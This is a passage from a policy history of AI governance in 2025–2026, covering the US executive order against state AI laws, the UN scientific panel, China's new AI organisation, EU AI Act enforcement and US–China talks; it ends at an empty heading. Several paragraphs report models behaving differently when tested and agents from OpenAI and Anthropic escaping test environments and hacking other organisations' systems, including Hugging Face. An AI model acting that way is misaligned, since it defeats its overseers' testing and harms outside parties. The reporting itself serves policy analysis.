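In 2025 the simplest argument against preemption was that Congress had nothing to put in place of the state laws. That April it had passed the Take It Down Act, on intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, but it had passed no rules for frontier models or automated decisions. A ten-year ban would have lasted until 2035. Supporters answered that the ban would push Congress to act. It seems at least as likely that the ban would have made Congress less likely to act, because companies already free of state rules would have had little reason to accept federal ones. This objection is weaker against a shorter ban, such as the three years of preemption proposed in 2026, and much weaker if the ban comes with a serious federal standard.

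States can also learn from one another's mistakes. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, Illinois added audits, and Colorado withdrew a law that its own legislators no longer supported. Ziosi and colleagues think California's experience can give Congress evidence for a federal law. Some conservatives agree with the basic approach. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Free State Foundation is more sceptical. It is right that legislators have had little chance to study the costs and benefits, but a moratorium would have removed the best opportunity to do so.

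Accountability is another reason to keep the states involved. If a federal regulator is understaffed or friendly to the industry, a state attorney general can still bring a case, and voters can replace an attorney general who fails to act. Cantwell similarly said after the July vote that states could continue to fight robocalls and deepfakes. States are less able to judge whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, because the federal government has most of the relevant expertise, some of which is classified.

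The California and New York laws let each state designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A company that follows the designated rule then complies with the state's, although New York still requires a copy of each report. Congress could therefore end the duplication in incident reporting without preempting state law, if it passed a rule as strict as the states' rules.

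## December 2025 to late 2026: the executive order against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after House Republican leaders gave up on using the defense bill. Because a president cannot preempt state laws by executive order, he told federal agencies to sue states, attach conditions to grants, and look for preemptive power in existing federal laws. He also asked two advisers to recommend new legislation. The agencies missed most of their deadlines. By December 2026 they had helped stop one state law, which many of the state's politicians wanted to replace, and no state appeared to have lost federal money over AI.

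### The text of the order

In the order, Trump made three complaints about state AI laws: that fifty different regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups; that some laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models; and that some regulate business outside the state. He required agencies to act against laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Congress had passed no such framework, so officials had nothing definite to compare a state law with.

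Colorado's AI Act is the only law the order singles out. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for LawAI, Bullock (2025) reports that a draft leaked in November also attacked California's SB 53 and dismissed concern about catastrophic risk as "purely speculative suspicion". The final text omits both passages, which Bullock thought made an attack on SB 53 somewhat less likely, though still probable.

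| Instrument | Deadline | Publicly known result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Joined one lawsuit against a state AI law; the department supported another |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11 | No list |
| Conditions on broadband grants | March 11 | No rules yet for the money at stake |
| Conditions on other federal grants | None | No money withheld |
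| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding | 90 days after the list | Not started |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | March 11 | A proposal in July, no final version |
| Recommendation to Congress | None | Published March 20; Congress has not enacted it |

### The litigation task force

The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9. The order made challenging state AI laws the task force's only job, and suggested arguing mainly that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it.

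The commerce argument relies on the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that some state AI laws break this rule.

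Bullock considers the argument weak, at least against the best-known laws. In the 2023 pork case, the Supreme Court indicated that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours local businesses over outsiders, and SB 53 treats a Texan developer the same as a Californian one. Opponents of state laws therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows courts to strike down an even-handed law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But *Pike* was about an Arizona rule that made a company pack its cantaloupes in the state to benefit local growers. A law meant to prevent catastrophes has a more serious purpose, and to strike it down, a judge would have to decide that the legislature had misjudged its benefits.

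Existing federal regulations help the task force even less, because hardly any deal with AI models. Bullock also pointed out that a company facing a costly state law could bring such a case without waiting for the government.

A company did bring the task force's first case, but on different grounds. On April 9 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists xAI's claims that the law compelled speech and favoured certain viewpoints, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the department's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the new policy.

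The department relied on equal protection, which the order does not mention. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the department alleged that the act compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. The reasoning is that a company liable for unequal outcomes has to take race or sex into account to even them out. The act also exempted the use of AI to increase diversity, which the department could present as permission to discriminate.

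Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* predicted a slower process, in which the Commerce Department would refer a law before anyone sued. The order does not require a referral, and the Justice Department acted without one. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the day the department intervened, and the court blocked enforcement three days later.

In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom calls this the task force's first win (WLF (2026)). The result came quickly, but the court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, and the state hardly defended it. Governor Polis had criticised the act since signing it, and legislators had already postponed it and were working on a replacement. Jung expects the department to have more difficulty in cases it brings without a private plaintiff. The equal-protection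 argument also does not apply to frontier-model laws, which do not deal with discrimination.

In August the department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view without becoming a party, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). When Trump signed the order, David Sacks said the administration would protect state laws on "kids safety", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation* reported. The filing is hard to reconcile with that promise, because Minnesota's ban protects children as well as adults.

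The department does not appear to have challenged the frontier-model laws of California, New York or Illinois. In November it set up another body, the Super Intelligence Task Force (the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence"). Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Bonk (2026), in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, describes its task as keeping "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology, which is different from suing states.

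### The list of burdensome laws

The executive order required the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. These had to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The disclosure category could cover SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, since both mostly require developers to publish and report information.

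The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes a business disclose plain facts about its product, and stricter when the subject is controversial. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. A developer could argue that the risk of an AI catastrophe is just as much a matter of opinion. California could reply that SB 53 lets each company write its own safety framework and mainly requires the company to describe what it does.

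One case has tested a similar argument. xAI sued in December 2025 over a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. Jenner & Block reports that a district court refused to block the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had not published its list by late April, and WLF reported that it still had not by late June. It does not appear to have published one since. The delay may be partly political. Republican states have passed many AI laws, so a consistent list would have to include some of the president's allies, while a list of only Democratic states would look partisan in court. The delay held up the broadband condition and the FCC proceeding, both of which depended on the list.

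### Broadband and other grants

The order tied money from the $42 billion broadband programme to state AI laws, as Senator Cruz had tried to do in the budget bill. About $21 billion remained after the administration cut the cost of the planned networks. States had hoped to spend much of it on things other than construction, so officials call it "non-deployment" money. The order required the Commerce Department to announce that states with onerous AI laws could not have any of it, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

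That qualification is important because an agency needs Congress's permission to attach conditions to federal money. Congress set a formula for dividing the broadband money and did not mention AI. To connect the two, the order claims that conflicting AI laws threaten broadband projects and the growth of applications that need fast networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since a law requiring transparency from AI companies has no obvious effect on laying cable.

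A recent ruling supports the states. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island found that the Transportation Department's attempt to make grant recipients help enforce immigration law was unlawful. The court held that the grant conditions exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

However, the broadband statute is unusually favourable to the government. It exempts the programme's decisions from the general law against arbitrary agency action, and in lawsuits under the statute, courts can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not apply when an agency exceeds its legal authority, but courts accept that argument only in narrow circumstances. Bullock concludes that nobody knows who would win.

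This has not yet been tested. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of the programme, postponed its guidance on non-deployment funds on March 6, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported that NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised members of Congress in June that the guidance would come "this summer". StateScoop reported that a September notice allowed states to pay for connections to some additional places, but NTIA said non-deployment uses would need separate guidance. States were still waiting for it at the end of September, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

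The delay has affected states regardless of their AI laws. In an April letter to NTIA, the Wisconsin governor's office (2026) complained of an "unnecessary delay" in releasing the state's $300 million. The money is therefore a poor means of pressure. A governor willing to repeal an AI law to get it would not know which law to repeal, or whether doing so would help.

Trump also told every agency to consider similar conditions for its discretionary grants. A state could keep its AI law and still qualify if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce the law while receiving the money. By Bullock's figures, discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives to state and local governments. Congress left agencies a lot of freedom over some of these grants, so a few such conditions might survive in court. As of mid-June, however,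 the White House had given no sign of withholding any money under the order, according to the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026).

### The FCC and the FTC

Trump wanted the FCC, which regulates telecommunications, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws, probably SB 53 and the RAISE Act. This was the only part of the order under which an agency might have written federal rules to replace the state ones.

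The FCC probably has no power to do this, because an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Courts have also become more sceptical of agencies that find sweeping new powers in old statutes. Bullock notes that Lawrence Spiwak, who strongly supports preemption, studied the case law and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The commission apparently has not begun, but it has not missed a deadline, because it did not have to begin until 90 days after the Commerce Department published its list.

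The FTC did more, four months late. In early July its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC is responsible for enforcing a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, found in Section 5 of the FTC Act, and the proposal applies it to AI in three steps:

1. Companies have led people to expect AI systems that try to give accurate answers and do what the user wants.
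2. A company that secretly steers its system towards ideological goals therefore deceives its customers. Ordinary mistakes do not count, and the company can avoid liability by disclosing its goals prominently.
3. If a state law requires that kind of steering, it conflicts with the FTC Act, which impliedly preempts it.

The proposal uses Colorado as its example, including the replacement law the state passed in May. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the concern that companies might adjust a model's outputs to protect themselves, since they might still be liable when customers use their products in ways that lead to discrimination.

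The third step is the weakest. If a company adjusts a hiring model's scores because of Colorado's law and tells its customers, it has deceived nobody and can comply with both laws. The FTC would then have to make an argument that is much harder to win: that the state law is an obstacle to the purpose of the federal one, perhaps because companies cannot fully explain such adjustments. Bullock had already observed that Colorado's original act banned only "unlawful" discrimination, so it could require an untruthful answer only if some other valid law already did. He found no case in which the FTC had used its deception power to preempt state civil-rights or consumer-protection laws.

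The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asked the commission to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of which AI answers are accurate enough, and that Section 5 cannot displace state AI laws that Congress has left alone. Even a final policy statement would not bind the courts, but companies could cite it when they challenge state laws, and it might worry those that adjust their models to reduce bias.

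### The recommendation to Congress

Section 8 of the order told Sacks and Michael Kratsios to recommend a federal framework that preempts state laws. Trump barred them from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state laws in three areas:

- **Child safety.** States could keep their protections for children. The order does not define the term, and Bullock noted that states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes as child-safety laws.
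- **Computing infrastructure.** States could keep their rules on data centres, except where Congress reforms permits for construction in general.
- **Government procurement and use.** States could decide what AI their own agencies buy and how they use it.

The order also allows exceptions for "other topics", without naming any. None of these exceptions applies to the lawsuits or the grant conditions, so the Justice Department can sue over a child-safety law.

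On March 20, 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the framework, states could not regulate the development of AI models, penalise developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, or unduly burden the use of AI for something that would be legal without it. The ban on regulating development would probably displace much of California's and New York's frontier-model laws. The White House also called for federal laws to protect children, intellectual property and free speech, but it opposed a new federal AI regulator and proposed no safety duties for frontier developers to replace those in state law.

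Congress clearly has the power to do all of this, so the recommendation avoids the legal problems of the other instruments. It is politically difficult, however, because Congress had already refused twice to override the states without giving the public something in return. Jung sees the recommendation as the administration shifting its effort from agencies to Congress.

### How states responded

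Most states continued to pursue AI legislation. Legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June. Illinois passed its frontier-model law almost unanimously. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." At the end of the year, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, still saw bipartisan interest in regulating AI, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026).

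According to the Associated Press, state legislators moved away from broad laws on AI bias and towards narrower subjects such as chatbots, hiring and catastrophic risk. But that shift began before the order, with Governor Newsom's veto in 2024 and Colorado's postponement of its act in 2025. Governor Hochul objected to the terms of the RAISE Act itself, although she signed the weaker version after Trump issued his threat.

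Utah is a clearer case of federal pressure. In February 2026 the White House sent legislators there a memo opposing a Republican's bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans, and the bill failed.

State attorneys general were not intimidated either. In September a bipartisan group of 26 urged Congress to create a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). On October 14, eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts for marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. They relied on general laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which predate AI and were not the order's target. Cases like these could continue even if the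 administration eliminated every state AI law.

### Law or deterrence?

The order had very little legal effect. Its one success in court was against a Colorado law that the state barely defended and that the legislature might well have replaced anyway. The lawsuit probably made the replacement quicker and more modest, since legislators were negotiating while a court order blocked the original. But xAI filed the suit, and it had commercial reasons to do so even without the executive order.

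The order probably had a larger effect as a deterrent, but that is harder to measure because there is no count of the bills legislators decided not to write. The threat should work best on Republican legislators, who have to get along with the White House, and on poorer states that need the broadband money. Utah fits that pattern. California, New York and Illinois, whose laws matter most to frontier developers, have neither reason to give in. Every missed deadline also made the threat less believable. Any later president can revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's, so a state that holds back because of it may only be postponing its law until 2029.

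## 2026: the summits, the United Nations and European enforcement

While the Trump administration was fighting state AI laws at home, India hosted the fourth summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park, a UN panel published its first report on AI, and China founded an international organisation of its own. None of this imposed a duty on developers of frontier models, but European law did, and on August 2, 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who break it.

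### The New Delhi summit

The AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from February 16 to 20. Its motto was a Sanskrit phrase meaning "welfare for all, happiness for all". The Indian government organised the preparations around seven subjects. One was safety, which had been the whole purpose of the Bletchley summit, and the others included skills, science and access to computing power.

Bengio's group published its second *International AI Safety Report* on February 3 to inform the discussions. More than 100 experts worked on it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The governments made little use of it in their New Delhi Declaration, where they favoured voluntary measures by industry and did not discuss biological weapons or loss of control. They were more interested in spreading the benefits of AI, and launched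 several voluntary platforms for sharing applications, research and safety tools. Some leading developers promised to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. Those promises are useful, since safeguards are often weaker outside English, but much less demanding than the Seoul promise to halt a dangerous model.

More than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States had both refused to sign in Paris, but India won them back with a text that required nothing of them. The United States could therefore endorse it while still opposing global governance. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit on February 20, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

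Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

The G7's digital ministers updated the reporting system for the Hiroshima code of conduct in May. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders did not refer to the Hiroshima Process in their texts from the June summit in Évian, France. The leaders had lunch with AI executives, and their most specific promises were about protecting children.

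The United States was leading a different kind of group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. It had 24 signatories by the end of June, including the European Union. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a separate statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. According to Tanner and colleagues, many members of Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models. Washington therefore still has a good deal of influence over other countries' AI policies, and it has used it for trade and supply chains instead of safety rules.

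### The UN scientific panel

On August 26, 2025, the General Assembly passed a single resolution to set up both bodies promised in the Global Digital Compact: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States did not ask for a vote on this resolution, although it forced a vote on another one at the same meeting, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* shows.

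The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. They assess existing research and report every year, but may not prescribe policy. Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI.

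Secretary-General Guterres chose 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, and the Assembly voted on the whole list on February 12, 2026. This time the United States requested a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links to a state-owned bank. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

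Governments have less control over this panel than over its climate counterpart, the IPCC. Developing countries wanted some say over how the panel works, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, had negotiated for the developing countries. Because governments could not agree, the resolution has no detailed rules of procedure. Almost everyone wanted to keep technology companies from influencing the panel, yet four of the 40 members work mainly for big American ones. But excluding such people would have deprived the panel of some of the few experts who know frontier models from the inside.

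The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote its first report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and published it on July 1. Its central warning, according to the UN's page for the *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but if they wait until the evidence is clear, they may act too late.

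Much of the problem lies in how AI is tested. In the full report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that governments mainly see the results developers choose to share. Models are also nearing perfect scores on more and more tests, and some can recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Agents are even harder to assess because they use tools and work for long periods without supervision. One study found that the length of certain software tasks they can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel saw no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and it saw growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

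The panel's other major finding was that the industry is concentrated in the United States and China. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

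The panel could not reach a confident conclusion on several important questions. For example, employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to others, but a Danish study found almost no effect on jobs or wages. The panel also found that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. That uncertainty matters because governments cite biological weapons as one of their main reasons for regulating frontier models.

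Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report defines AI without mentioning the people who build it, which makes them harder to hold responsible. This is a fair criticism of the definition but less so of the report as a whole, because the panel attributed harm mainly to design and deployment decisions and noted that private firms decide which safeguards to use and when to release a model.

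The speed of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI may prove more valuable than any single finding. On September 21 it published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which assessed an incident that summer in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By comparison, an IPCC assessment cycle takes six or seven years. According to the panel, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could control more capable ones. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company can spread across borders. Publishing such briefs while governments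 are still paying attention means that they get less scientific scrutiny than the panel's annual reports.

A second brief, in November, was about how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found documented benefits from specialised tools in health and agriculture.

### The Geneva dialogue

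The first full session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, though other counts are higher. The American government, which had stayed away from the launch in 2025, sent an adviser from Kratsios's office to speak about AI adoption and economic growth. American companies were keener to take part in that week's events, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic joined several heads of state on a new commission on extending access to AI.

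The dialogue produced a summary by its two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI has great promise as well as wide-ranging risks, and countries need the capacity to use it well, not just access to it.
- Differences in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop and govern AI.
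- Governments and companies must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the United Nations is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Few governments would object to these points, which place no requirements on developers. The dialogue could not have gone much further, because its mandate covers discussion and a summary, not negotiating rules. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that more conversation adds little because researchers and civil-society groups documented many of the harms long ago. They want the dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits, which would need the consent of the governments most opposed to them.

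The resolution does provide for one step beyond talking. The chairs of the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. It is unclear what these could contain. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal assessment by Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns for EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares what governments said in Geneva. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted to base AI governance on international human-rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Many participants called for some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace and security.

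The three lawyers think universal access to AI is the only shared theme that could lead to actual commitments. This fits the consultations before the meeting, where Tanner and colleagues report that governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. In 2023 some researchers suggested offering poorer countries access to AI as an incentive to accept common safety rules. The UN may end up working on access without the rules, which would help many countries but do little about the dangers of frontier models. Aneja and Gupta doubt that access would even help those countries, because they think the UN too readily assumes it is desirable.

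In its session starting in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue both bodies. Guterres, their most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Meanwhile, China was building an institution in which it would have much more influence. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, nine days after the Geneva dialogue ended. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and is meant to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Guterres attended the signing.

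Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan were among the first signatories, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Iran, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and three others followed on July 31, according to Fudan University (2026). In November China became the first country to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. By then the organisation had 38 founding members but was not yet fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

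A treaty gives the organisation a firmer legal basis than the UN dialogue has, but it will not necessarily do more about safety. Its published aims are to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and China has mostly promoted it as a way to help other countries develop their own capabilities. Experts at a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments. They also noted that it had no Western members and said that few African countries had joined. The last point seems mistaken, since The Next Web counted ten African founders.

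China is the only member with a large frontier-model industry, so the organisation could limit such models only if China accepted limits on its own companies, which China could do without the organisation. China can offer the other members technology, training and a place to agree on standards that suit Chinese products. Those are good reasons for a country like Tanzania to join, and the members would give China a ready group of supporters in any wider negotiation.

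### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules for frontier models, and they apply to any company that offers a model in its market, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk, which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, carry heavier duties. Their developers must:

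- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will
- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and attack

The Act gives few details, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that shows developers one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in the summer of 2025. Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, but by signing the code it accepted a similar duty in Europe. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law and show in some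 other way that they do.

Developers who follow the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a death within ten days. California's reporting rules did not cover an AI model that hacked another company, but the European rules plausibly do, if the law applies to models still being tested.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can restrict a model or take it off the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, whereas California can fine the same company at most $1 million per violation. More importantly, California mostly checks whether developers follow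 their own frameworks, while the Commission can decide that a developer's safeguards are not good enough. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Other parts of the Act are running late. In the summer of 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI:

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the amendments |
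|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's powers over those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI or that content is artificial | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

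The delay came about because companies pressed for it and because the technical standards they were supposed to follow were not ready. European bodies approved the first of these standards only in mid-2026. Rules for a few very rich developers are easier to defend than rules for thousands of ordinary businesses, and Europe made much the same choice as the American states. Colorado weakened its law on hiring and lending software, while California and New York kept their laws on frontier models.

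The Commission may soon face the first big test of its powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October, the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to an article in The Next Web that month.

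Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, so that a laboratory does not need to satisfy a regulator before it runs an experiment. If this argument succeeds, the law will barely regulate the stage at which these incidents happened. The Council of Europe's treaty has a similar gap.

The Commission could reply that its guidelines apply the duty to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, beginning with training. A developer can hardly reduce a model's risks if it ignores them until release, but guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission could also reply that the Act excludes testing "in real world conditions" from the exemption. This second argument seems weaker, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and these companies did not plan for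 their agents to act outside it. The Commission's case would be easier if a model involved was already on sale. The companies may dispute fines for anything that happened before August 2, including the Hugging Face breach.

An investigation could end in promises instead of a fine. The Commission has reason to be careful about imposing a large one, because the Trump administration has repeatedly objected to European rules for American technology companies and could respond with tariffs. But if the Commission does not act on incidents that the companies themselves disclosed, developers will have less reason to take its powers seriously.

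### Autonomous weapons

The UN panel and dialogue cannot discuss military AI, so governments negotiate elsewhere about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack a target without further human intervention. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members include the United States, China and Russia. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, the members agreed in Geneva to start developing international rules.

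Experts have two years to write a text. The governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, an article in The Science Diplomat that month. The United States had proposed a slower, five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Guterres has called for a treaty for years and repeated his appeal for controls at the Geneva dialogue in July.

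The members decide by consensus, so any of them can block the final text. This gives the countries with the most advanced weapons a reason to stay in the talks, but also lets them weaken the outcome. Supporters of a ban could instead negotiate a treaty among willing countries, as others did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

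## 2024 to 2026: talks between the United States and China

The United States and China develop nearly all of the most capable AI models, so a limit on frontier models would have little effect unless both accepted it. Their governments first held talks on AI in 2024 and resumed them in 2026. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they had not published rules for either.

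### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed to hold the first talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The head of North American affairs at China's foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting more as diplomacy than as a technical exchange. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

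Biden and Xi got further on one narrow point when they affirmed in Lima on November 16, 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither can check whether the other keeps its word. The statement does not cover AI that detects a supposed missile launch or advises the person who decides, where a mistake seems more likely. But it was clear, and both governments published it.

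### Beijing, May 2026

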